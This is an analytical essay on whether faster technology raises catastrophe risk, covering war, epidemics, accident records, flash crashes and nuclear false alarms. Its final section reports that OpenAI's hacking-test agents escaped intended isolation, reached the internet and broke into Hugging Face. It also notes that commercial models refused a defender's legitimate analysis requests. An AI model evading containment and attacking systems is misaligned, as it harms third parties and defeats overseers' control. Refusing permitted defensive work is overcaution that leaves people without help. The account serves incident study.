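In his 2011 book *The Better Angels of Our Nature*, the psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case that violence has declined. Taleb attacked it in an essay that called the long peace a statistical illusion, and Pinker replied in *Fooled by Belligerence*. He agrees with Taleb that war deaths are heavy-tailed and that a catastrophic war remains possible. He also agrees that wars between great powers grew more destructive from 1500 to 1945. But he claims that wars among great powers and developed countries have fallen almost to zero since then, and that luck is an unlikely explanation.

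Most of Pinker's evidence for this comes from outside the war statistics. Governments have shortened military service and reduced the share of national income they spend on their armed forces. Developed countries no longer seriously consider attacking one another. Conquest of territory had almost disappeared when Pinker wrote, although Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 has since been a large exception. Scholars had described many of these changes more than thirty years before he wrote, so they did not invent them to explain a peace that had lasted for decades.

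This kind of information could settle the question sooner than a century of counting wars. But using it requires judging which changes prevent wars, and a government can reverse most of those changes faster than historians can detect a new trend. Cirillo and Taleb accept that someone might have a convincing theory of why the future will be more peaceful, and deny only that the death tolls show it will be.

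Pinker also thinks that war could have become less likely while the worst imaginable war became more destructive, so he doesn't claim that the world is safer overall.

### What a constant rate of war implies

Between 1823 and 2003, armies acquired railways, machine guns, aircraft and nuclear weapons, and world output grew enormously. Ten large wars began in the 26 years from 1914 to 1939, and five began in the next 64. If large wars scaled with the amount of change, measured by doublings of world output, they would have become roughly one and a half times as frequent after 1950, because output doubled about every 26 years between 1900 and 1950 and about every 17 years after that.

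Clauset's counts are much more compatible with a fall in the frequency of large wars than with a rise. At 95 percent confidence, five large wars in 64 years rule out an average rate above one every 6.1 years, which is almost exactly the average before 1940. Half the earlier rate would fit the postwar count well.

Clauset cannot explain why the rate appears so stable, and calls it a "profound mystery". He raises the possibility that opposite trends have cancelled out. Europe became more peaceful after 1945, while conflicts became more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia. Technology could have contributed to both trends.

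A constant rate of wars above a given death toll also means a falling rate of wars that kill a given share of humanity. The world had about six times as many people in 2003 as in 1823, so a war had to kill six times as many people to kill the same share. On Clauset's curve, wars six times as large are about 2.6 times as rare. He objects to scaling by population when testing for trends, because this assumes that doubling Canada's population would increase the violence of a war in Yemen. His objection is sound for testing whether people have become less warlike, but it matters less for estimating the risk to humanity as a whole.

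Even without a rise in the frequency of large wars, Clauset's model gives a 43 percent chance of at least one war within a century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. If civilians died in the same proportion as they did then, a slightly larger war would kill 1 percent of today's world population, and the chance of such a war would be about 40 percent per century.

That estimate comes from past wars, and nuclear weapons were used in only one of them. Cirillo and Taleb point out that no war in ancient Italy could have harmed people in Australia, whereas a conflict in the Middle East could now start a world war. If major wars had become half as likely but would now kill ten times as many people on average, the expected number of deaths would be five times as high. Nuclear weapons may have helped prevent major wars by giving governments more to fear from them. If so, technology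 has made such wars less frequent but potentially more severe.

### Extreme epidemics since 1600

The rate of epidemics has clearly changed over time. Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled a worldwide record of large epidemics over four centuries. They measure an epidemic's intensity as deaths divided by the world's population and by the epidemic's duration. The number of epidemics varies widely over time, but the distribution of their intensities keeps the same heavy-tailed shape, so they can estimate the chance of an extreme epidemic from the frequency of more ordinary ones.

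In an earlier conference version, they estimate that the yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu of 1918–1920 has ranged from 0.27 to 1.75 percent since 1600. In their later paper, they estimate that under present conditions such an epidemic would occur on average once every 400 years, with a range of 332 to 489. This is a yearly chance of 0.25 percent, about as low as at any time in the record. By this measure, epidemic risk has been among its lowest during the period of fastest technological change.

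The estimate depends on the assumption that whatever prevents ordinary epidemics reduces the chance of extreme ones in the same proportion. Vaccines and antibiotics work best against diseases that doctors already know how to treat. A new virus may spread before anyone has a vaccine, as happened with COVID-19, so the present chance of an extreme epidemic could be higher than the number of ordinary epidemics suggests.

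Marani and colleagues also expect the risk to rise. They calculate that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, based on estimates of how fast environmental change is increasing the spread of diseases from animals to people. A tripling would raise the chance of an epidemic as intense as the Spanish flu to about 0.75 percent a year. The chance over fifty years would then be 31 percent, compared with 12 percent at the present rate. Even the higher rate is less than half of the historical peak. The projection also depends on the emergence of new diseases continuing to accelerate, and the evidence for this acceleration is disputed.

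Their estimate for a much worse pandemic is far less secure. In the conference version, they assume that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive, and conclude that a pandemic that kills most of the world's people would happen at least once in 12,000 years on average. The Spanish flu killed about 2 percent of humanity, so they had to extend the curve to death tolls many times higher than that of the worst epidemic in their data. Our species' long survival is also a poor test of the estimate, because for most of that time people lived in small, scattered groups, and disease could not easily spread between them.

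### New diseases and more outbreaks

The best-known evidence that new diseases are appearing faster comes from a 2008 study by Kate Jones and colleagues. They listed 335 times since 1940 that an infectious disease had newly emerged in people. According to *Global Emerging Pathogens, Poverty and Vulnerability*, the number rose from just over 20 in the 1940s to almost 100 in the 1980s, when AIDS began to spread, and then fell to about 80 in the 1990s. Jones and colleagues concluded that the long-term rise remained after they corrected for scientists' growing effort to find and report diseases.

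Part of the rise depends on what counts as a new disease. *Infectious disease emergence and global change* criticizes the list for including 64 cases of drug resistance, seven of them in the same species of bacterium. These are not new diseases in the ordinary sense, but they are a danger created by technology, since the use of antibiotics favours microbes that can survive them.

*Emergence of epidemic diseases* argues that the graphs from the 2008 study do not clearly show diseases emerging at an increasing rate, apart from a jump in bacterial infections in the 1980s and a modest increase in diseases from wild animals. Other scientists have cited the same study to support both the claim that new human viruses appeared at a steady rate of two a year over the past century and the claim that new diseases are emerging at an unprecedented rate.

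In *Global rise in human infectious disease outbreaks* (2014), Smith, Goldberg and colleagues counted outbreaks instead of new diseases, analysing 12,102 outbreaks of 215 diseases between 1980 and 2013. According to CTV News, the number of outbreaks rose from fewer than 1,000 between 1980 and 1985 to nearly 3,000 between 2005 and 2010, and the increase remained significant after the researchers allowed for better reporting. But the number of cases per person declined over the same period, according to Healio's *Recorded outbreaks, unique diseases increased since 1980* (2014).

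These figures give little direct information about catastrophes. The 12,102 outbreaks caused a little over 44 million cases in total, and most infections are not fatal. An epidemic would have to kill nearly twice that many people to reach 1 percent of the world's population today. The decline in cases per person could also reverse in a single year, because one large pandemic can cause more cases than thousands of ordinary outbreaks.

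The number of recorded outbreaks can also rise because one disease reaches many countries or attracts many reports, even if epidemics do not start more often. *Global distribution and health impact of infectious disease outbreaks, 1996–2023* covers 3,013 outbreak events in World Health Organization reports. Influenza accounts for 771 of them, including 127 in 2009, when a single influenza pandemic spread around the world.

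### What technology adds and what it removes

The ten causes that scientists cite most often for new and returning diseases, listed in *How to make predictions about future infectious disease risks*, include both effects of technology and failures of protection. Changes in land use bring people and livestock into contact with wild animals, and travel and trade carry infections to new places. Medical procedures and climate change are also on the list. It also includes poor health, contaminated food or water, and the failure of public health programmes, all of which wealth and technology can help to correct.

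Brown University (2014) reports that 65 percent of the diseases in Smith and colleagues' data came from animals, and that these caused 56 percent of outbreaks. Clearing forests and keeping livestock exposed people to animal diseases long before industrialization, but modern transport can carry an infection from a remote village to a large city within a day.

Nobody has measured how much each of these causes contributes. Most studies that link a disease to a particular cause only describe what happened and rely on the researchers' interpretation. The outbreak counts are therefore consistent with at least two explanations. Travel and land use may be starting more outbreaks while sanitation, vaccines and better treatment keep them small. Or doctors may be finding many small outbreaks that earlier generations would have missed, and researchers' corrections for this may be incomplete. Either explanation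 would fit a rise in recorded outbreaks and a fall in cases per person, but only the first implies that the underlying danger has grown.

Technology has increased the danger from smallpox at some times and reduced it at others. Spanish ships carried the disease to Mexico, where it caused the first of the eleven catastrophes since 1500. Vaccination later eradicated it, and the last natural case occurred in 1977. The last person to die of smallpox, in 1978, worked above a laboratory in Birmingham, England, that kept the virus for research. The virus is now known to survive only in laboratories. The remaining danger therefore comes entirely from human activity, but so far it has been tiny compared with the danger vaccination removed.

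## Accident records of industrial and computing technologies

Unlike records of wars and epidemics, accident records for many technologies can be compared with counts of how often people use them. This comparison makes it possible to tell whether accidents are increasing because a technology has become more dangerous or only because people use it more.

### Use, accident rate and severity

The yearly number of accidents is the product of two quantities:

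$$\text{accidents per year} = \text{uses per year} \times \text{accidents per use}$$

Suppose people use a product a million times a year and have one accident in every 10,000 uses, or 100 accidents a year. If use then grows to ten million times a year while engineers make the product twenty times safer, people will have one accident in every 200,000 uses, or 50 a year.

This calculation leaves out severity, which can rise while accidents become rarer.

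If growth in use is taken as a proxy for technological change, step 2 of the argument implies that the accident rate per use will stay level and the number of accidents per year will grow with use.

### Commercial aviation

Airlines have done much better than that. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) covers larger commercial jets since 1959, except those built in the Soviet Union, its successor states or China. The table compares the ten years to 2025 with the ten years before. Its third column is the change in the accident rate multiplied by the 22 percent growth in departures, which agrees with the change in the number of accidents that Boeing reports.

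| | Change in rate per departure | Implied change in number | Change Boeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accidents | −35% | −21% | About −20% |
| Aircraft lost | −58% | −49% | Nearly −50% |
| Fatal accidents | −60% | −51% | About −50% |

The fall is just as clear over a longer period. Boeing's totals average 10.8 fatal accidents a year from 1959 to 2015 and 3.1 a year from 2016 to 2025. Deaths on board fell from about 514 a year to 112, even though airlines flew far less in the early decades. The figure of 112 leaves out Air India Flight 171, which killed 241 people on board in 2025, because an international review group had not yet assigned the crash to a category. Including it would raise that figure to 136.

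IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts propeller aircraft with turbine engines. It recorded 51 accidents in 38.7 million flights in 2025. Eight of the accidents were fatal, killing 394 people on board. Airlines had one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights between 2012 and 2016, and one for every 5.6 million between 2021 and 2025.

Progress on lesser accidents has been slow. IATA's *Safety Report* (2026) gives an average of 1.27 accidents per million flights over the last five years and 1.31 over the last ten. Inflation may be part of the reason. An event can qualify as an accident if repairs cost more than 1 million dollars, and IATA has not raised that limit since 2005, so some damage that once cost too little to count now qualifies.

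Accident rates depend on more than the technology. Over the last five years, African airlines had 9.4 accidents per million flights and North Asian airlines had 0.18, a fiftyfold difference between regions that can buy the same aircraft. IATA stresses the role of investigations. Governments completed only 63 percent of the accident reports required for 2019 to 2023, and African governments completed only 19 percent. But regions that complete more reports do not always have fewer accidents. Russia and its neighbours completed the largest share, 81 percent, and still have an accident rate well above the world average.

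Jet airliners were most dangerous when the technology was new. Types that airlines have since retired, such as the Comet and the Boeing 707, had 5.65 losses per million departures over their working lives. The rate has been 0.17 for the older Airbus A320 family and 0.16 for the Boeing 737 models of the late 1990s. The later 737 MAX has a higher rate than either, at 0.27, but that figure is based on only two crashes.

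This early danger means that faster invention could still bring more accidents, since every new technology may start with a dangerous period. Aviation succeeded because learning outpaced growth in the use of a single technology, which is a different problem from new technologies arriving more quickly.

### Nuclear power

A plane crash can kill only the people on board and some on the ground, which limits how bad the worst crash can be. If there is a limit to what a nuclear accident can cost, no accident has reached it yet.

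Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, compiled a list of 174 nuclear events between 1946 and 2014. They searched published sources for nuclear terms in the same sentence as words such as "accident", "leak" or "meltdown". An event qualified if it was unintentional, took place at a nuclear energy facility or elsewhere in the fuel supply, and killed someone or did at least $50,000 of damage. They added up each event's costs, from lost property and evacuation to fines, and counted each death as $6 million. They measured frequency as the number of events per operating reactor, using only events that cost at least $20 million because smaller ones often go unreported.

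The simplest curve fitted to the rate of costly nuclear events falls by about 5 percent a year, from roughly 16 events per thousand reactors in 1970 to 2 per thousand in 2014. A curve with a break at the Chernobyl disaster of 1986 fits better. It shows the rate dropping at the break from about 10 per thousand to 4, with no clear change since. The number of reactors also levelled off around 1990, so the worldwide total has stayed fairly steady at about one costly event a year.

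The median cost of an event fell from $283 million before 1980 to $77 million afterwards. But the costs after 1980 are extremely heavy-tailed. An event ten times as costly is only about 3.5 times as rare. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost $166 billion, nearly 60 percent of the total for all 174 events.

With a tail this heavy, any forecast of the average cost depends on the worst accident the forecaster considers possible.

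| Largest accident considered possible | Expected cost per year |
|---|---|
| As costly as Fukushima | $1.5 billion |
| Ten times as costly | $5.4 billion |
| A hundred times as costly | $20 billion |

In 2015, Wheatley and colleagues estimated a 50 percent chance of another nuclear accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years, one as costly as Chernobyl within 27 years, and one as costly as Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania (1979) within 10 years. They warned of "tremendous estimation uncertainty". The published version, *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017), gave 60 to 150 years for Fukushima and 10 to 20 years for Three Mile Island. A 50 percent chance within 60 to 150 years corresponds to an average gap of about 87 to 216 years between such accidents. None of these estimates accounts for reforms made after Fukushima.

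Much of the result depends on cost estimates for a few disasters. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost about two and a half times as much as all the other events combined in the 2015 version, and nearly five times as much in the 2017 version.

Two of the three researchers later helped build a replacement for the list. In *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) collected about 900 events, more than 90 percent of them with official sources. They describe their database as much higher in quality than Sovacool's earlier one. They consider it misleading to count accidents at weapons plants and experimental reactors when estimating the risk of commercial power. The fifteen costliest events on the 2015 list include one at Rocky Flats, an American weapons plant, and one at a Soviet plutonium works near Kyshtym. Because both happened in 1957, removing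 them would not affect the fall in frequency, which starts in 1970, or the heavy tail after 1980.

Cost is also a poor measure of danger. An event that almost melts a reactor core may cost almost nothing, while the third most expensive event on the 2015 list, at $15.5 billion, released no radiation. In that accident, at Tsuruga in Japan in 1995, coolant leaked from the Monju reactor, which then stayed shut for more than fourteen years.

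Reporting bias also affects the list. The newspapers searched were in English, which may help explain why North American reactors had three times as many recorded events per year as Western European ones. Wheatley and colleagues also acknowledge that the industry probably reported more small events after Three Mile Island, which would lower the median cost even if reactors had not become safer.

### Industrial disasters

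The main source for industry more broadly is EM-DAT, a worldwide database kept by the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters (CRED) in Belgium. It includes an accident if it kills at least ten people, affects at least a hundred, or leads a government to declare an emergency or ask for foreign help. EM-DAT lists 1,054 industrial disasters between 1995 and 2021, which killed 29,708 people. Half of the disasters were explosions. Industrial disasters have become less frequent since 2004.

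CRED's *Technological Disasters* (2022) adds transport accidents and others such as stampedes, for a total of 5,390 disasters and 166,068 deaths from 2000 to 2021. In a linear fit, annual disasters fell by about 12 a year, from about 370 to about 120, and annual deaths fell by about 357 a year. Transport accounts for two-thirds of the drop in disasters. World output roughly doubled over the same period, so disasters per unit of output fell about sixfold.

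Most road crashes are too small to meet EM-DAT's threshold for inclusion. CRED notes that the World Health Organization counted 1.35 million road deaths in 2016, about eight times as many as EM-DAT records for all technological disasters in 22 years, and that road deaths were still rising. In EM-DAT's *Specific Biases*, CRED also says that disasters just large enough to qualify are more likely to be missing than big ones.

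Better reporting has raised the recorded number of natural disasters. *Incompleteness of natural disaster data* (2024) measures this effect by comparing large events with small ones. Records of the deadliest disasters were fairly complete even in earlier decades, so if only small disasters appear to become more frequent, better recording is the likely cause. Our World in Data's *Is the number of natural disasters increasing?* also attributes part of the rise to better reporting. If records of technological accidents improved in the same way, these accidents declined more steeply than the records show. In particular years, however, underreporting may exaggerate the decline. CRED suspects that some accidents went unreported in 2020, during the pandemic.

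All these disasters together killed about one five-hundredth as many people as a single catastrophe at the 1 percent level would. The decline is good evidence about factories, ferries and buses over two decades, but little evidence about the rare events that make up most of the danger to humanity.

### Market crashes that last less than a second

Computers can fail faster than anyone can react. Neil Johnson and colleagues looked for such failures in American share prices between 2006 and 2011. *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology* (2012), a preprint of a paper published the following year, reports 18,520 sudden crashes and spikes. It defines a crash as a run of at least ten price falls, with no rise in between, that took more than 0.8 percent off a share's price. A spike is the same pattern upwards.

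Crashes shorter than 650 milliseconds and spikes shorter than 950 milliseconds were especially frequent. Johnson and colleagues attribute this to an abrupt transition from people and machines trading together on longer timescales to machines trading alone, because people can't respond that quickly. Many of these machines may follow similar rules and react to the same signal at once.

More than ten events occurred per trading day, but almost none did lasting harm. When one share loses 1 percent and regains it within seconds, some traders gain what others lose. The count is also not adjusted for the amount of trading. Automated trading grew quickly in those years, so crashes would have to increase faster than trading to show that trading had become less stable.

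A sudden crash can also happen without faulty software. Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, compared such events across different years and found that liquidity, the supply of offers to buy and sell near the current price, plays the dominant role. When few offers are waiting, even an ordinary order can use them up and move the price sharply. The events followed a similar pattern in every year studied, but prices recovered to different degrees, a difference Henrichs and colleagues attribute to the mood of the market.

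Speed does limit the available safeguards. Nobody can halt a half-second market crash by hand, so exchanges have to set automatic limits beforehand. The much larger crash of May 2010 took minutes, which left people some time to act.

### Counts of AI incidents

Recorded failures and misuses of artificial intelligence are rising. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, has 362 incidents for 2025, up 55 percent from 233 for 2024, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

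The OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects incidents automatically and more broadly. AI News reports that its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. That is more than the other count recorded in a whole year, which suggests that the totals depend strongly on where people look and what they include.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that the counts for past years also change as contributors add old incidents. Its examples of notable incidents include a fake video of Ukraine's president surrendering and the use of AI to monitor American prisoners' telephone calls. A simple count gives them equal weight, although they differ in kind and severity.

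The counts also do not account for how much people use AI. If use grew by more than 55 percent from 2024 to 2025, recorded incidents per use fell. If journalists also became more interested in AI failures, the true rate may have fallen further. The figures are therefore about as consistent with AI becoming safer as with AI becoming more dangerous.

### Perrow's normal accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. He developed this theory after studying the accident at Three Mile Island, where individually minor faults combined in a way nobody had foreseen. A valve stuck open, an indicator light suggested that it had closed, and the misled operators cut back the water cooling the reactor.

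Perrow thought such accidents need two conditions. One is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect one another in ways operators can't predict or see. The other is tight coupling, meaning each step follows quickly from the last, with little slack and few chances to stop. A nuclear power station meets both conditions. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a mistake in one department seldom brings down another, and a dam is tightly coupled but simple.

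Usual remedies such as backup systems can make matters worse, because they add parts that can interact in new ways. Perrow also argued that complex systems need operators who are free to improvise, while tightly coupled systems need strict procedures imposed from above. He doubted that one organization could provide both.

A group of researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, replied that some organizations run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. The examples they studied were air traffic control, a nuclear power station and American aircraft carriers. On the carriers, officers gave orders by rank during routine work, but at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most about the problem. Even a junior sailor could stop a landing. Crews trained constantly, and commanders praised people who reported their own mistakes.

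The Berkeley group chose these organizations because they were successful, so their good records don't show how often the same methods fail elsewhere. Carrier crews also handle thousands of landings and see at once when one goes wrong, and few operators of systems that could cause a catastrophe get that much practice.

The aviation record doesn't show which side is right. Perrow called an accident "normal" because it follows from the nature of the system, not because it happens often, so a 60 percent fall in the fatal accident rate is compatible with a few accidents that nobody could have prevented. His practical conclusion was that people should give up technologies whose worst accident would be too severe to tolerate, which in his view included nuclear weapons and nuclear power.

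Perrow's theory concerns how systems are put together, and faster invention is relevant to it only indirectly. Operators learn about unexpected interactions by running a system for years. If engineers replace its parts every few months, much of that knowledge is out of date before anyone can use it. Computers can also tighten coupling, as automatic trading does by removing the delay in which a person might have stepped in.

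### Small accidents as a guide to large ones

Safety managers have often assumed a fixed ratio between minor and major accidents. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, proposed that for every major injury there are 29 minor ones and 300 accidents with no injury. If the ratio held, an industry could reduce major accidents by reducing minor ones.

The share of jet accidents that are fatal has fallen over time. In Boeing's figures, it is 29 percent for all accidents since 1959 but 10 percent for those in the last decade. The common accidents also differ in kind from the deadly ones. According to IATA, the most frequent types in 2025 included tails striking the runway and damage on the ground. Loss of control in flight, a leading cause of death, did not happen that year.

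Nuclear engineers use a more careful method. They examine near misses, which they call precursors, and estimate for each one the probability $p_i$ that it would have ended with damage to the reactor core if more had gone wrong. Adding up these probabilities gives the number of core-damage accidents to expect:

$$\text{expected accidents} \approx \sum_i p_i$$

For example, 20 precursors in 1,000 reactor-years, each with a 0.5 percent chance of core damage, give 0.1 expected accidents, or one in 10,000 reactor-years. In *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018) applied this method to the United States and found that the rate fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island, a trend that actual meltdowns are too few to reveal.

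The method can miss dangers that nobody has imagined. Engineers calculate the probabilities with models of each power station, and 30 percent of the significant American precursors between 2000 and 2010 involved sequences of events that those models did not include. Some models put the chance of core damage at 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year. The world had accumulated about 15,000 reactor-years by 2018, so at that rate there would have been an 86 percent chance of no core damage. Five commercial reactors had suffered core damage by then, three of them at Fukushima. Even if Fukushima counts as one accident, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 1 in 2,000. This rules out the low figure as an average over the whole record, though it could still be right for the best modern reactors, because designs have improved since the 1970s.

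Large accidents may also follow a different pattern from small ones. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette plotted the radiation released by nuclear accidents and found that four, at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima and Kyshtym, lay far above the rest. Their curve for smaller releases would predict about one accident of this size. They call such outliers "dragon kings" and suggest that beyond a certain point one failure sets off another until nobody can control the process. Four accidents are a small sample, and the measure doesn't track harm closely, since Three Mile Island scores almost as high as Chernobyl. Ayoub and Sornette again found a separate group of extreme events in a later study of near misses, *Comprehensive empirical assessment of nuclear power* (2022). They attribute 95 percent of the risk to external causes, and calculate that new designs that dealt with these causes could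 reduce accidents on Fukushima's scale to about one in 300 years of worldwide operation.

Large accidents can get worse even as small ones are better controlled. After 1980 the typical nuclear event became less costly while the costliest became more extreme, a pattern that Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette say often occurs in complex engineering systems. The nuclear evidence for it is thin, since it depends on two or three disasters and on uncertain costs. Still, the pattern is a reason not to treat a decline in minor accidents as proof that a major one has become less likely.

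### When the first failure may be the last

Jet engineers and pilots have had 2,219 accidents to learn from since 1959. The nuclear industry has had far fewer serious accidents, but each prompted changes. After an experimental American reactor went out of control in the 1950s, designers had to ensure that a reactor's own physics would slow the reaction as its power rose. Three Mile Island led to realistic control-room simulators, and Fukushima led to designs that can cool a reactor for a long time without mains power.

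This kind of learning requires people to survive the failures. Suppose engineers need $k$ failures to make a technology safe, and each failure has a chance $q$ of being a final catastrophe. The chance of surviving all of them is $(1-q)^k$, as with draws from Bostrom's urn. If ten failures are needed, that chance is 99 percent when one failure in a thousand is final, 35 percent when one in ten is, and 0.1 percent when half are. Ordinary accident records come from technologies where $q$ is zero for humanity as a whole, so we can't infer from even a good record how learning would work at higher values.

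Learning from accidents also takes time. Investigations routinely take more than a year, according to IATA. That is short compared with the decades for which airlines fly a type of aircraft, but long for software that its makers replace every few months.

When accidents are rare, people can learn from near misses if they recognize them. The official scale for nuclear events runs from 0 to 7 and gives a near miss at most a 3, even if it had more than a 10 percent chance of becoming a level 7 disaster. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues argue that such an event should score a 6, because each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below it. Engineers can also learn from deliberate tests, such as crashing an empty car or running a new reactor at low power. These tests require a way to keep any failure small, which nobody has for a war between nuclear powers or for a new virus that spreads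 before its carriers feel ill.

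## Case reports: near misses and the time left to respond

The world has come close to nuclear war when warning systems falsely reported that an attack had begun. This section covers those false alarms alongside a stock market crash and a recent break-in by AI agents because in each case events threatened to move faster than people could understand and stop them.

### The American false alarm of 9 November 1979

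Early on 9 November 1979, the screens at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Other command centres saw the same picture, so it did not look like a local fault, as Wright (2015) explains in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents, quotes an account by Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA. A military assistant telephoned Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report the launch of 250 Soviet missiles. Brzezinski knew that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, and he asked for confirmation before calling him. In a second call, Brzezinski heard that the number was 2,200. One minute before he planned to call Carter, he learned in a third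 call that other warning systems showed no launches.

By then, ten fighters had taken off, bomber crews had boarded their planes, and the president's airborne command post had left without him. Accounts of the timing differ. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NORAD recognized the error in three minutes. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, when satellite data showed no missiles. By either account, the check took much of the time the president would have had for a decision.

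Software that simulated an attack had somehow passed from a test into the live display, though newspapers mistakenly reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. After four months of investigation, General Hartinger, NORAD's commander, wrote that his staff could not reproduce the failure and did not know whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. He reported strict new safeguards and plans for a test centre separate from the working system.

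Those measures dealt with one fault, and a different one appeared seven months later. NORAD's computers constantly sent messages giving the number of missiles launched as 000. On 3 June 1980, some of the zeros turned into twos, which the Pentagon blamed on a 46-cent chip. Bomber crews started their engines. This time NORAD launched no fighters, and commanders stood the crews down because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. The error came back on 6 June. In 1985 the GAO, Congress's audit office, testified that NORAD now had backup equipment but that false events had not stopped (*Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*).

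### The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983

The Soviet alarm came in 1983, a much tenser year. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) describes an American intelligence review that concluded the United States might have inadvertently put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" that year.

Shortly after midnight on 26 September, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had minutes to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. He reported a false alarm. He later said that he had not expected an attack to begin with only five missiles and had not fully trusted the new system, but that he had not been certain. Ground radar found nothing. The system had registered sunlight on high clouds as missile exhaust, and engineers later added a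 cross-check with another satellite.

Soviet leaders expected to have even less time in future. Their satellites and radars could give them 15 to 30 minutes of warning, according to The National Interest's *In 1983, America and Russia Almost Slipped Into a Nuclear War*, but the Pershing II missiles the United States was about to place in Europe could hit the western Soviet Union in as little as eight minutes.

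During the 1980s, Soviet engineers built a partly automatic system called Perimeter. If nuclear weapons were exploding and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could launch the retaliation. Such a system gives leaders less reason to fire on an unconfirmed warning, because retaliation no longer depends on their survival. But it leaves the last decision to a handful of people who know little beyond their instrument readings. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, was uneasy about this.

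### The stock market crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell almost 1,000 points, or about 9 percent, and recovered most of the loss within half an hour. The two federal market regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, published a joint account that September. At 2:32 p.m., an investment firm had started a program to sell $4.1 billion of stock index futures, contracts whose value follows the market as a whole. The program adjusted its pace to the volume of trading, regardless of price. Automated trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them to one another, which raised the volume, so the firm's program sold faster.

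By 2:45 very few buyers were left. An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then stopped trading for five seconds, and prices began to rise. The pause gave buyers enough time to return, though a committee could not have decided anything in five seconds. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

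The United States already had rules for halting the whole market, but the fall was not deep enough to trigger them. Within five weeks, regulators approved a rule that automatically halted trading in a single large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10 percent in five minutes. They later replaced it with price bands, which automatically block trades outside a set range.

### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

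In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet and away from one another.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research investigated the attack while working at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The attack began on 11 July. According to OpenAI, the agents went from running commands on one Hugging Face machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under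 13 hours.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion, removed the attackers and disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing where it came from. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's own systems led its staff to begin shutting down the tests five and a half hours later. They found Hugging Face passwords and keys among the agents' files and on 20 July asked Hugging Face to cancel them. As Willison (2026) recounts in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible when it heard that Hugging Face had already cancelled the passwords and keys because of the attack.

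| Earlier event in 2026 | Days until OpenAI identified its agents as the source |
|---|---|
| 26 May: agents reach the internet against the rules, and an internal team sees signs of it | 55 |
| 27 June: first security alert | 23 |
| 8 July: agents reach the internet again | 12 |
| 11 July: attack on Hugging Face begins | 9 |
| 16 July: Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 |

Brzezinski had minutes, whereas OpenAI's staff had two weeks between their first security alert and the attack. On 27 June they traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test and decided they did not need to stop it. On 5 July they found that agents had taken over a shared internal service, so they shut it down and closed the gap. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as missed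 warnings, and OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have triggered a faster response. Although the attack itself moved quickly, the longest delay came from people not recognizing what the signals meant.

It is not entirely clear what ended the attack. Hugging Face closed the way in and rebuilt the affected machines. But many of the agents had already stopped early on 12 July, when their test runs ended, and Wijk and colleagues could not find out why so many ended then. Their inquiry did not cover OpenAI's response, so the dates of the internal alerts come from OpenAI alone.

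OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behaviour. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert of the most serious kind is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI is also building a way to stop tests automatically when nobody answers. It claims that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in, but Wijk and colleagues did not check this. The attack spread over a weekend, and Hugging Face promises in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a severe alert will now reach someone within minutes on any day of the week.

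Faster technology also helped the defence. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours, which it says would usually take days. The commercial models it tried first blocked its requests because their safety rules could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it ran a freely available model on its own machines.

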